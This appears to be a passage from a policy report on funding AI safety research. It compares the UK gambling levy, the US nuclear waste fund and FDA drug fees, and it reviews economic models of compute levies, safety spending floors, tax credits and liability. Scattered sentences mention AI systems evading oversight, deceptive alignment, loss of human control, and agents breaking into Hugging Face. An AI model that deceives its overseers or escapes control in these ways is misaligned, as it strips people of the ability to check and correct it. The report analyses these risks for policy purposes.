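The suspicion of influence did harm whether or not the report was right. *Gambling Disorder in the United Kingdom* (Bowden-Jones, Hook and colleagues, 2022) reports that many British universities, researchers and clinicians could not accept money that came through an organisation dependent on the industry, some because they saw a conflict of interest and others because their institutions forbade it. The National Health Service (NHS) cut ties with GambleAware in 2022 for a similar reason, according to Vixio's *GambleAware’s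 Demise Stokes Fears Over Future Of UK Research, Treatment*. An AI safety fund that relied on donations, like the voluntary industry funds set up since 2023, could lose independent researchers in the same way, even if the donors never interfered.

Bowden-Jones and colleagues wanted a 1% levy, with an independent body such as the Medical Research Council awarding the research money. The government introduced something close to this in April 2025. Most companies pay a percentage of their gross gambling yield, which is what they keep of customers' stakes after paying out winnings. The official guidance, *Statutory gambling levy*, gives these rates:

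| Type of business | Share of gross gambling yield |
|---|---|
| Online gambling and gambling software | 1.1% |
| Casinos and betting shops | 0.5% |
| Bingo halls, adult gaming centres and bookmakers at racecourses | 0.2% |
| Family entertainment centres, pool betting and gaming machine suppliers | 0.1% |

The levy raised just under £120 million (about $160 million) in its first year, well above the forecast of £90–100 million. Treatment gets 50% of the proceeds, prevention 30% and research 20%. A company that refuses to pay risks losing its licence, a minister told the House of Lords (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

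Gambling companies asked for places on the bodies that oversee the money. They argued that an advisory group without them would lack expertise and might be biased against gambling, which they also considered a conflict of interest. The government filled the board with officials from its own departments and from the Scottish and Welsh governments. Its list of possible advisers includes clinicians, academics, charities and people harmed by gambling, but not gambling companies.

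The levy greatly increased research budgets. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the umbrella body for the research councils, and the Gambling Commission had £22.1 million for gambling research in 2025–26, according to Innovate UK's *UK’s largest independent gambling harms research centre launches*. Before the levy, the research councils had awarded about £3 million in roughly five years, and GambleAware had spent about £9 million on research in 2022–23. UKRI has used the new money for an evidence centre run by four universities, 19 research partnerships and 32 rapid reviews of existing evidence. It is too early to judge the quality of the research or whether it will reduce harm.

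Money alone would not have solved the problem. The government found that gambling had low status as a research subject and that a few people had produced most of the British studies. Researchers also still depend on gambling companies for data about how customers behave. The government planned for UKRI to "explore how best to work with" companies on sharing it, which is much weaker than giving researchers a right to obtain it. AI safety researchers with a new fund but no legal right to test frontier models would depend on developers in the same way.

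The old donations may still affect who gets grants. *The politics of the Gambling Levy money* (2026), an opinion piece in LabourList, alleges that officials rejected newer, independent charities on vague grounds while approving older ones that had built up reserves from industry money. It also alleges that the industry had used voluntary funding to promote "responsible gambling", which focuses on the gambler's behaviour instead of addictive products. An AI fund could become similarly biased if it mostly paid for studies of how users misuse models and neglected studies of the decision to build them.

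The awards fit the complaint about older charities, though they don't prove unfairness. In 2020, the Betting and Gaming Council gave £10 million to GamCare and YGAM. *OHID expands gambling-harm funding to £39.7 million across 40 organisations* (Evans, 2026) reports that the two charities have now received provisional grants of just over £4 million and £3 million from the levy. Together, these make up 18% of the £39.7 million set aside for charities and community groups in England for 2026–28. Years of industry funding may have made them the strongest applicants, so even an honest panel could choose them. Officials have also widened the list since the spring. *OHID Adds Gambling with Lives and Gamban to Levy Prevention Fund* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that they added seven groups on 6 November, including Gambling with Lives.

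### When the government controls the money

Britain reduced the industry's influence by giving more power to ministers. The regulations that created the levy set its rates, but not how much goes to research, prevention and treatment. The culture secretary and the Treasury have the final say on that split, so they could move money away from research without asking Parliament to change the regulations.

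Several health organisations objected to giving so much control to the culture department, which leads on gambling policy. The LabourList article claims that the department opposed higher gambling taxes, as the industry's lobbyists did. An American AI safety fund run by CAISI would raise a similar concern, because CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, which exists to promote American business.

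A government could also use a fund against companies it dislikes. It might pay for hostile studies of one developer and ignore the same faults in another whose owners support the president. Gambling companies have some reason to worry about the new funders, since Vixio reports that senior NHS figures have called the industry "predatory". The word may be fair, but a company would be less willing to share data with researchers if it thought their funder had already judged it.

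Earmarked money can also pile up without achieving its purpose. Under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, American utilities paid the government a tenth of a cent for each kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity they sold. In return, the Department of Energy was to start taking away their spent fuel by 1998. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site to study, the state fought the plan for decades, and the Obama administration abandoned it. The department has still not opened a permanent repository for the utilities' fuel.

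Customers paid the fees through their electricity bills for three decades. The fees stopped in 2014, after a federal appeals court ruled that the department could not justify charging for a disposal programme it had dropped. The fund has since grown with interest to more than $40 billion. Congress must vote each year before the department can spend any of it, and meanwhile the Treasury borrows the balance and spends it on other things. Taxpayers have also paid utilities more than $10 billion in damages because the government failed to collect the waste.

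Nuclear waste needed one enormous site that a single state could resist, whereas an AI safety fund could support hundreds of separate projects. But the safety fund would be just as vulnerable if it needed an annual vote. A Congress looking for savings could collect the levy, leave most of it unspent and count the balance against the federal deficit without repealing the law that earmarks the money.

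### Fees that pay for drug review

American drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since 1992, and these now cover most of the cost of reviewing new drugs. In exchange, the FDA negotiates deadlines for its decisions with the industry and promises to meet them. The law authorizing the fees expires every five years unless Congress renews it, and each renewal follows another round of negotiations.

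The companies got the faster approvals they paid for. In a 2002 report, the US General Accounting Office found that the typical time to approve a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. It also found that the share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose only slightly, from about 3.1% in the eight years before the fees to 3.5% in the eight years after.

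The deadlines may have done more harm than those averages suggest. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline went on to have more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that earlier access to drugs had saved at least twice as many years of life as could have been lost to unsafe drugs. On this evidence, the fees probably did more good than harm, but they gave the industry influence over what the FDA worked on. At first, the FDA could spend the fees only on reviewing new drugs, not on monitoring those already on sale.

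Drug companies want fast reviews, whereas AI companies may not want the research that a safety levy would make them fund. AI companies would therefore have even more reason to use a renewal to narrow the research agenda.

### Rules that could protect a fund

A law should set rules for spending the fund's money as well as collecting it. Collection worked in all three cases, but spending failed in the nuclear fund, which depended on an annual vote. An AI law could avoid such a vote by transferring the levy to the safety fund automatically. The law could also guarantee a minimum share for research outside the companies, which British law does not do for gambling. A guaranteed share would be harder to divert, but it could keep funding work that was no longer useful.

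Governments may also cut existing safety budgets when the levy money arrives. Suppose a government already spends $100 million a year on AI safety and a levy raises $200 million. If the government then withdraws its own $100 million, research gains only half of what companies pay. The drug-fee law guards against this by letting the FDA collect fees only when Congress keeps its own funding at a set level.

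Ministers could set the fund's purpose and budget but leave scientists to choose the projects, which is called arm's-length grant making. This would remove the objection that kept many British researchers away from GambleAware's money. Evidence that it produces more research is limited. *Treatment of harmful gambling*, a review of British studies, suggests that places with levies or earmarked gambling taxes, such as Australia, may have produced more treatment studies, but it recommends a systematic comparison before anyone relies on that.

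Conflict-of-interest rules should be strict for people who decide on grants and looser for those who only advise. The fund could bar developers' employees and shareholders from voting on grants. It could also make officials wait a year or two before joining a company affected by their awards. Banning everyone who has ever worked for a developer would be a mistake, because the field is so small that the fund would struggle to find competent reviewers. Companies could still submit public written comments on research priorities.

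Guaranteed access to models is probably the most important rule, and Britain's levy has no equivalent. FDA reviewers see a company's trial data because the company can't sell the drug without their approval. An AI law could similarly require every developer that pays the levy to let approved researchers test its models. A regulator, not the developer, would settle disputes about access and decide whether security concerns justify delaying a paper. The fund should also buy compute for researchers so that they do not need donations. Much of this compute would have to come from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which have their own interests in AI, but a contract would put the fund in a stronger position than researchers who ask for free compute.

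Published records make favouritism easier to find. *VCSE sector gambling harms prevention and resilience funding* lists every charity grant from Britain's prevention budget, so anyone can calculate how much goes to charities that the industry used to support. But a list of grants doesn't show why other applicants were rejected. A safety fund could give rejected applicants their scores and the reasons for the decision. It could also require grantees to publish their results even when a method fails.

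An expiry date, or sunset clause, forces a legislature to reconsider a fund that isn't working, but it also gives the companies that pay the levy a regular chance to bargain over it. Britain's gambling levy has no expiry date, but the government must review it by 2030. In the public consultation, 49% supported a review every five years and 51% opposed it, mostly because they wanted one every three. Three years would suit AI better, because the research priorities could change completely in five. The nuclear case is a reason to add a rule that suspends the levy if the fund leaves most of its money unspent for several years.

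### What company teams do better

The best argument against a public fund is that company researchers know the systems and can act quickly. When Chen and colleagues used AI agents to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, the work took about 60 hours. Outsiders could not have tried it without Anthropic's permission. A research council might need six months to invite proposals, review them and sign contracts, and the developer could have replaced the model by then.

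Britain's experience supports the complaint about slowness. Gambling companies had to pay by October 2025, but charities in England learned whether they had won prevention grants only 13 days before the new funding period began in April 2026, according to SBC News' *UK charity GLEN raises concerns over switch to government-backed bodies* (2026). GLEN, a network of people harmed by gambling, asked why officials had not continued existing grants for two or three years while they worked out what was needed. It warned that small charities often had no other income and that services lost in the funding gap would probably never return.

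GambleAware closed in March 2026. NHS England's *Gambling Harms Treatment Programme* took over responsibility for treatment on 1 April, while ministers were preparing to abolish NHS England, as SBC News (2026) reported. An AI safety fund could cause similar damage if it replaced existing donors before it was ready to pay. Safety researchers who lost their grants could easily find work at a developer and might not come back.

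Slow funding matters less for research that takes years anyway, such as developing new ways to verify a company's claims, or for repeating a developer's experiments to check its results. For urgent work, a fund could let its staff approve small grants within days and review them afterwards. It could also pay researchers to work inside a developer for a year, with a contract that protects their right to publish. They would learn the systems as well as the company's own team does, but after a year of working alongside that team, they might find it harder to criticise their colleagues.

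## Would a mandate or a levy make AI safer?

A large compute floor could make a catastrophe much less likely if developers use the compute for real safety research and apply what they learn. A levy of 1% or 2% would barely change how much compute developers buy, so almost all of its effect would come from the research it funds. Both conclusions come from economic models. Like Jones's estimate of optimal spending, these models rest on an assumption about how much a given effort improves safety, which nobody has measured.

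### What a higher price for compute does

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager model a race between AI developers. Each developer buys compute and splits it between safety and performance. A developer's chance of winning rises with its performance relative to its rivals'. The winner collects a prize unless someone causes a disaster, in which case every developer suffers a loss instead.

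Two equations describe what the compute buys:

p = B × Xₚ^β

s = A × Xₛ^α ÷ p^θ

- **p** is performance, and **s** is safety, expressed as the odds that the developer avoids a disaster. If s is 4, the odds are 4 to 1, or 80%.
- **Xₚ** and **Xₛ** are the compute used for performance and for safety.
- **α** (alpha) and **β** (beta) are the percentages by which safety and performance rise when the compute for each rises by 1%.
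- **θ** (theta) is the percentage by which safety falls when performance rises by 1%.
- **A** and **B** describe how good the developer is at producing safety and performance.

When compute gets more expensive, developers buy less of it, so they do less safety research but also build weaker systems, which are easier to make safe if θ is above zero. Among identical developers, a higher price makes a disaster less likely if θ is greater than α/β, and more likely if θ is smaller.

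For example, let α and β both be 0.5, so that four times the compute doubles the result. Each developer starts with odds of 4 to 1, and then a price rise makes it halve its compute for both safety and performance:

| θ | Odds of avoiding a disaster | Chance of causing one (20% before the price rise) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.4 to 1 | 23% |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 5.7 to 1 | 15% |

Real developers would also change how they split their compute. Jensen and colleagues let them do so and found the same dividing line, although they checked it by computer for many combinations of values and did not prove it. (A sentence in their introduction reverses the condition, but the equations and the formal claim agree with the version given here.)

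It isn't clear which side of the line AI falls on. Jensen and colleagues expect θ to be low where customers insist on safety, as buyers of driverless cars do. They also cite evidence that as language models grow, they become more helpful and less harmful at similar rates. If so, cheaper compute could make AI safer. But θ would be high if more capable systems found new ways to evade oversight.

At the rates in most proposals, a compute levy would do little good or harm just by raising the price of compute. If a 1% levy led developers to buy 1% less compute, the chance of a disaster in the last row of the table would fall from 20% to 19.9%. Jensen and colleagues did not model what a government might do with the proceeds.

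A compute floor works differently because it changes how a developer splits its compute between safety and performance. Jensen and colleagues did not model one, but their equations suggest how strong its effect could be. If a developer with θ equal to 1 raised safety from 5% to 25% of its compute without buying more, its chance of causing a disaster would fall from 20% to about 9%. Most of that reduction would come from the extra safety research and the rest from lower performance.

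### Subsidies can backfire

A government could spend a levy's proceeds on cheap compute for developers it considers careful. In the model, a huge subsidy to one developer makes a disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. This works only if the prize for winning is fixed, because a developer that also profits from every improvement in performance would have a reason to keep improving performance.

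Smaller subsidies are riskier. Subsidising a developer that considers a disaster especially costly may lead its less worried rival to cut corners to keep up. For many of the parameter values that Jensen and colleagues tried, subsidising the less worried developer was safer, because a comfortable lead gave it room to spend on safety and the more worried developer didn't cut corners as much. When safety became much harder to achieve as performance increased, giving no subsidy was safest.

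These results concern subsidies for all of a developer's compute. A subsidy that only its safety team can use, such as the one IFP suggests for alignment teams, does not directly make performance cheaper. But the developer could still move some of that team's existing compute into capability research.

Another option is to charge only developers that behave dangerously. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (The Anh Han and colleagues, 2020) models this in a race that lasts many rounds, with the danger growing each time the winner skips safety precautions. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, taxes on unsafe development and subsidies for safe development can both reduce risk, but only the taxes can go too far and hold back useful innovation. A regulator would need to know which developers skipped precautions, which is harder than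 counting chips.

### How competition changes the result

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between safety and speed. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more into speed and the danger from AGI rises. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off.

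Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on how dangerous AGI is depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. A levy that takes resources from every developer should therefore delay AGI, but could raise or lower the danger when it arrives. The economists list regulating resources and giving firms ways to commit themselves among the policies that can help in some circumstances. A compute floor would do both, because it restricts how developers use a resource and assures each one that its rivals face the same restriction.

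Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would hold back without a law requiring it. In their model, safety methods improve at a steady rate that neither firm controls. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of those methods, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. The firms can race at full speed or advance only as fast as safety methods improve.

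Safety spending doesn't appear in the model, but if a mandate or levy made safety methods improve faster, the firms would have more reason to pace themselves. Racing gains a firm less when it can safely go almost as fast. Two limits determine what happens:

- Below (1 − g) × (α − β), the danger is too small to stop the firms from racing.
- Above (1 − g) × α, racing all the time no longer pays, even against a rival that always races.
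- Between the limits, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

In this model, g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the fastest possible speed of AI development. The parameter α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them.

If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. A constant danger of 0.9 whenever capabilities are ahead of safety lies between them, so the firms might race or might not. Raising g to 0.6, which makes safety progress a fifth faster, lowers the limits to 0.4 and 0.8. The danger is then above both limits, and racing all the time no longer benefits the firms. But if the danger starts at zero and grows only slowly as capabilities pull ahead, the firms may keep racing however fast safety improves.

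Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators in each company could help by revealing the company's progress early. The auditors needed for a compute floor could do the same if the law let them report on capabilities as well as compute. Their reports might be useful even if the extra safety research achieved little.

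### Where the extra safety compute should come from

Gan's model has a single developer, which starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. It can take extra safety compute from either of the other two uses. The model covers a period of rapid progress, from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms the top human experts. At full speed this period lasts 18 months, and the developer's compute doubles every six months.

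The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Part of the danger builds up with every month that a powerful model is in use, and part comes from each step to a stronger one. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces both. If H is the total danger over the period, the probability of catastrophe is:

P = 1 − e^(−H)

At full speed H is 1.39, which gives 75%.

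Half of the developer's safety learning comes from watching its models in use, which needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute spent on safety. Raising that share from 5% to 25% therefore speeds up safety learning by only 62%.

Taking the compute from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also keeps the developer at each dangerous level for longer. Taking it from customers has neither effect. On balance, a unit of compute taken from capability research reduces the total danger 25% more than one taken from customers.

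But slower research also makes customers wait longer for better models, and for the half of the developer's compute that capability research will no longer need once it is finished. If they could use all of that compute, their share would rise from 45% to 95%. Every month of delay would then be a large loss, and customers would lose less if the safety compute came from their current service. If they could use none of it, they would lose little by waiting, so taking the safety compute from capability research would be better for them. Customers lose the same amount either way when they can use 63.5% of the compute after the period ends.

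That threshold depends heavily on Gan's assumptions. It falls to 43% if customers value extra service almost as much as the service they already have, and rises above 100% if extra service quickly loses value to them. Capability research is the cheaper source, however much compute customers can use, if the threshold is above 100% or if capability research takes more than 64% of compute at the start. Gan concludes that Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 suggest slowing capability research would be cheaper, but the accounts don't separate research from free users and internal use, so the true research share may be below 64%.

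The AI Futures Project's proposal settles the matter by law, since its minimum for customers forces capability research to give up the compute.

### Why early spending helps more

In the main comparison, Gan allows customers to lose 11.5% of their service over the 18 months, about two months' worth. That loss would let a developer devote a constant 14.8% of compute to safety instead of 5%, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. With the same loss of service, the developer could instead start with more than a third of compute in safety and cut the share back to 5% halfway through the gain in capability, which lowers the probability to 51%.

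Early safety research does more good because its findings protect against all the danger still to come. It also takes less away from customers, because the developer has fewer chips and weaker models to offer them at that stage.

The table compares these plans with a levy and with a constant floor of 25%, assuming customers give up the compute in each case. Gan did not calculate the figures for the levy and the 25% floor, but they follow from the paper's equations.

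| Plan | Safety's share of compute | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 75% |
| Levy of 2% of compute, spent on safety compute | 7% | 71% |
| Constant share, Gan's limit on lost service | 14.8% | 58% |
| Early spending, same limit | Over a third, falling to 5% | 51% |
| Constant floor of 25% | 25% | 46% |

The levy looks worthwhile for its size, but the calculation assumes that outside researchers learn as much from each chip as the developer's own staff. Under the 25% floor, customers would lose about a quarter of their service during the period, more than twice the loss under Gan's plans.

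The timing result counts against the AI Futures Project's proposal to start the floor low and raise it over time, unless the government raises it before the dangerous period begins. A slow start during that period would waste the months when safety research is most valuable. But Gan assumes that safety researchers can make good use of a sudden increase in compute, which is doubtful while there are so few of them. In the model, spending later could be better only if safety research becomes more than three times as productive over the period. AI agents that do research might raise productivity that much.

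### How far to trust the 75% and 51%

Gan presents these results as conditional scenarios, not forecasts. Both the 75% and the judgment that greater caution would lower it to 40% come from an example by the AI Futures Project. Gan treats this caution as a 12-month pause and uses the drop to set how effective safety research is. On that assumption, early spending lowers the probability to 51%. The result would be 58% if the pause lowered the probability only to 50%, and 43% if the pause lowered it to 30%.

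Some readers may find a starting probability of 75% far too high. Early spending lowers a starting probability of 25% to 14%, and one of 10% to about 5%. The plan roughly halves the risk in each case because Gan assumes that safety research is equally effective in all of them.

The danger also ends once the developer reaches the last level of capability, on the theory that AI still under control then can help keep its successors safe. When Gan instead let the danger continue, the probability of catastrophe was 99% under a constant plan with the same limit on lost service.

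The paper models one regulated developer, so rivals matter only through a rule that the developer may not fall more than 12 months behind its original schedule. The developer has no profit motive and obeys the regulator. Gan covers competing developers in a companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Gan discloses using Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and takes responsibility for having checked its output.

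### Safety research that speeds up AI

Some safety research makes AI more capable, so a floor could bring dangerous systems sooner. The loss is modest if this happens only as a side effect. If every unit of safety compute in Gan's model advanced capabilities as much as a unit of capability research, raising safety from 5% to 14.8% of compute would bring the end of the period forward by about a month. Developers would still know much more about safety than without the increase.

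Relabelling capabilities work as safety research would be far worse. If the developer took the extra 9.8% from customers and used it all for capabilities, Gan's equations would give a 77% probability of catastrophe instead of 58%. The risk would then be higher than with no floor.

Gan also tests what a regulator needs to know before fixing the shares, using 13 versions of how safety research might work. In the ten where safety compute doesn't advance capabilities, the best fixed plan comes within 0.3 percentage points of what a fully informed regulator would choose. In the other three, where it does, the gap reaches 5.9 points at the main limit on lost service, even if customers can use all the compute that capability research frees. The regulator then requires too little safety research, because customers get better models sooner and could have given up more compute within the same limit.

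Auditors could measure how much a new safety method also improves a model's capabilities by training the model with and without it, then calculating how much more compute the version without it needs to match the other. They could also check, a year later, which results funded by the safety budget the developer had used to make its best model more capable.

### Voluntary work that a rule displaces

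A developer may do less safety work of its own once the law requires some or a public fund pays for it. Some Indian companies that had spent more than the legal minimum on social causes cut their spending towards that minimum. In the model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, a developer that thinks safety is easy to achieve spends less on it, so a fund that finds cheaper safety methods could also lead developers to cut their own research. If the invented developer paid a $0.3 billion levy and cut its own safety compute by $0.15 billion in response, the levy would lose half its benefit.

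Displacement can also occur between companies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a regulator that sets minimum safety standards for the creator of a general-purpose AI system, for the specialists who adapt it to particular uses, or for both. Weak standards that apply only to the specialists can make the product less safe. Stronger standards for both can leave everyone better off, because each side can rely on the other to do its part. The study concerns product safety, not spending, but it suggests that a spending floor covering only some of the companies involved could also backfire. A creator might, for example, leave problems for the specialists to fix because the law holds the specialists responsible.

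A floor could also displace precautions that don't count towards it. For example, a developer that had met its percentage might be less willing to delay its next release.

Records from before the law would reveal such cuts only if they covered delays and staff as well as compute. A public fund could run a better test by listing research topics that deserve money, funding a random half of them and checking whether developers then shrink their own teams more on those topics than on the rest. With dozens of topics, this could produce useful evidence even if the law covered only five companies.

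### Safer systems used more boldly

Better safety methods may encourage a company to take more risk, which economists call offsetting behaviour. Jensen and colleagues give the example of a company that can allow its driverless car only on motorways or also on city streets. If the car is safer, the company may decide that the car is ready for the city.

AI agents present the same choice. An agent might cause a serious accident once in every 10,000 tasks, and new monitoring might halve that rate. If the company then lets the agent do three times as many tasks without supervision, the number of accidents rises by half, even though the company could honestly report that its product had become twice as safe per task.

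In Gan's model, the developer never responds in this way. The constant plan lowers H from 1.39 to 0.86, so the benefit would disappear if the developer used its models boldly enough to make them 61% more dangerous at every stage. Fudenberg and Koh's model includes a version of this response, in which firms that pace themselves turn every improvement in safety methods into faster development. This is harmless in their model because a firm faces no risk if its development stays level with safety methods. Real companies can't measure precisely how far safety methods have advanced, and a company that overestimated this would be in danger sooner.

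To find out whether companies behave this way, a regulator would need to know how much freedom they give their systems. Useful records would include how long agents run without human review, which outside systems they can reach and how many tasks they do. Accident rates alone would be misleading, so companies should also report total accidents and near misses.

### Research that nobody uses

Safety research makes a model safer only if its developer adopts the results. A method may work on small models and fail on large ones, as happened with one of the best methods that Wen and colleagues' agents produced. It may also make a product slower or more expensive, which gives a developer competing closely with others a reason to leave it out.

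In Gan's model, everything the developer learns reduces the danger. If it used only half of the extra knowledge that the constant plan produces, the probability of catastrophe would be 66% instead of 58%. The loss could easily be greater with a levy, since outside researchers often don't know how a company builds its models and can't make it use their work. A floor is better in this respect because the people who discover a method work for the company that could adopt it, though companies don't always do what their safety teams recommend.

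Gan would judge safety research by how much it reduces the assessed danger, not by the number of papers or test results. For each large project funded by a floor or levy, auditors could start by recording whether any developer was using its results two years later. They could then test each method in use by switching it off in a copy of the model and repeating the safety tests. If nobody had adopted a method, or switching it off made no difference, it would have been a poor use of the money.

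## Would liability, tax credits or direct safety rules work better?

A spending floor regulates how much developers spend on safety, but the public wants a low risk of disaster. A developer that made its models much safer with a cheap change in training would still have to spend its full quota, while one that spent $4 billion on research nobody used would comply. A floor rewards higher costs, as the American rule for health insurers does.

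The main reason to regulate inputs anyway is that auditors can count chips and money, but nobody can observe the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose one developer runs a 1% risk of catastrophe each month and another runs a 0.1% risk. The first has an 89% chance of avoiding one for a year and the second a 99% chance, so a regulator learns almost nothing from a quiet year about which developer is safer. Rules based on outcomes suit harms that happen often, such as fraud, because regulators can compare companies' records and companies can learn from penalties. The AI Futures Project points out that checking afterwards doesn't work when a single failure is irreversible.

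### Tax credits and penalties

In *Racing to Safety* (2026), University of Alabama law professors Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose using the tax code instead, with a tax credit for safety research and incentives for customers who buy secure AI products. The government would also recapture tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work. They argue that credits can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable.

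Eyal and Arbel's 2025 draft, whose abstract appears on TaxProf Blog, also included escalating tax penalties. In a review on the same blog, Doron Narotzki describes surcharges on companies that create preventable risks, such as by releasing a system that causes foreseeable harm to critical infrastructure. The proceeds would fund independent safety research and better benchmarks. This resembles a safety levy, but researchers could not rely on the money because it would arrive only after something had gone wrong.

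The research credit is modeled on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewarded companies for developing treatments for rare diseases. Arbel (2026) writes in *Catalytic Regulation* that drug companies already had plenty of money, and that the Act's tax credit changed where they spent the next dollar. He sees the same allocation problem at OpenAI, which by his account gave its safety team 1% to 2% of its compute after promising 20%.

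A tax credit of ordinary size would probably raise safety spending much less than a floor would. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025) proposes a rate of 25%. The hypothetical developer spends $0.6 billion on safety under the strict definition. If it kept its own contribution constant, the credit would raise the total to $0.8 billion, with taxpayers providing the extra $0.2 billion. To reach the $4 billion required by a one-third floor, the developer would have to increase its spending by 6% to 7% for every 1% fall in cost, which would be an extraordinary response.

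A credit is also worth little to a company that owes no tax. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly pay no federal corporate income tax, so the government would have to pay them the credit in cash or let them save it for profitable years. OpenAI still seems to care about such credits. In June 2026, it asked the Treasury to modernise a computer-related rule in the general research credit, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (2026).

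A tax credit would need a definition of safety research just as much as a spending floor would. Arbel calls this the most serious objection to research subsidies. He replies that companies already have enough incentive to invest in capabilities, so elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy would be irrational and could damage their reputations. That may be true of new money, but companies could relabel old spending without an elaborate scheme. A developer that reclassified $1 billion of its present research as safety would collect $250 million from taxpayers without changing anything, whereas under a floor it would only avoid an expense.

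*Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel, 2025), a draft paper, proposes that the Internal Revenue Service demand detailed safety documents and use its experience of judging research claims, according to a summary. Narotzki reports that the paper acknowledges that tax officials may lack the expertise and that companies may lobby for weaker standards or move abroad.

Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) reports two conditions that would make the 25% credit harder to abuse. Companies would have to publish their findings and spend more than they did the year before. Even with the second condition, the credit could be very generous, depending on what it covers. If the invented developer raised its safety spending from $600 million to $610 million, a credit on the whole amount would pay it $152.5 million for $10 million of extra research. A credit on the increase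 alone would pay $2.5 million.

Arbel's customer credit does not require judging research projects. He gives the example of a 10% tax credit per token for businesses that use certified AI systems. The credit would also influence foreign developers that sell to Americans, much as US tax advantages for efficient appliances led Korean manufacturers to redesign their products. But if all of the hypothetical developer's $20 billion in sales qualified, the credit would cost taxpayers $2 billion a year, more than three times what the company spends on safety.

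Officials would also have to decide which products are safe. Arbel suggests certifying qualities such as resistance to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only while it expects people to be checking. He admits that a full set of criteria may not exist yet. Scores on many safety benchmarks correlate with general capability, so early certificates might go to the most capable models rather than the safest.

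### Liability and mandatory testing

A liability rule makes a developer pay for the damage its systems cause. Economists treat it as a corrective tax charged after the harm occurs. The developer can choose the cheapest way to prevent harm, and nobody has to define what counts as safety research. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) show in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that this works perfectly in their model if the developer can pay for all the damage and agrees with society about the risk. It fails if the developer is more optimistic than society.

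Suppose a new model is worth $10 billion to its users, who pay the developer that amount. The regulator thinks the model has a 10% chance of causing $200 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is then $20 billion, so the regulator would keep the model off the market. The developer honestly puts the chance at 2%. It expects to pay $4 billion in damages and make $6 billion, so it releases the model. In general:

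Developer's expected gain = society's expected gain + (N + χ) × (Hₛ − H_d) × μ

- **N** is the number of households, and **μ** (mu) is the number of users.
- **χ** (chi) is the developer's own exposure to the harm, from 0 for none to 1 for the same as a household's.
- **Hₛ** and **H_d** are the harm that society and the developer expect each user to cause each household.

In the example, society expects to lose $10 billion. The developer expects to gain $6 billion because the difference in beliefs adds $16 billion to its estimate.

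Limits on what a company can pay make the problem worse. If the developer in the example could lose at most its $10 billion of revenue, it would expect to pay only $1 billion, even if it accepted the regulator's 10% estimate. Insurance may not cover the rest. Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have tried to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies.

A regulator could charge the expected damage in advance. A $20 billion tax would stop the release in the example whatever the developer believed. In the model, such a tax fails at a subtler task, which is deciding how many people should try a system before its general release. The best number of testers is:

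Testers = κ × (α × Λ × N ÷ κ)^(1 ÷ (1 − α)), up to a maximum of κ

Here κ (kappa) is the number of testers that guarantees useful information, and α (alpha) describes how the chance of getting that information grows with the size of the test. Λ (lambda) is the expected later benefit of the information divided by the immediate expected cost of exposing another person. Optimistic developers have a higher Λ. If α is 0.5, a developer whose Λ is twice the regulator's would want four times as many testers as the regulator would. A single tax rate can't correct the choices of developers with different beliefs, and if the regulator asked developers for their beliefs, they would pretend to be more worried to pay less tax.

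Guerreiro and colleagues therefore prefer direct control in two stages. The regulator first either allows a full release or limits the system to a fixed number of testers, then uses the results to approve or withdraw it. The limit works the same way for every developer that is at least as optimistic as the regulator, so the regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. They consider Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model in April 2026 a voluntary version of this approach.

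The 2023 version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles) recommended a different remedy, which combined mandatory testing with liability. In that version, developers chose how novel to make their systems, and under regulatory approval alone they designed systems that were too risky. This problem can't arise in the 2026 version because the developer has already designed its system. Real regulators face both risky designs and optimistic developers, which is a good reason to keep liability alongside testing and approval.

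The model suits harms that spread with use, such as misinformation, better than it suits an AI system's escape. In the model, testing on fewer people does less damage. But the number of customers did not affect how far OpenAI's agents got when they broke into Hugging Face. If a release can't be reversed, the two stages become a single decision to allow or forbid it, and the regulator must rely on its own estimate of the danger.

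### A ceiling on assessed risk

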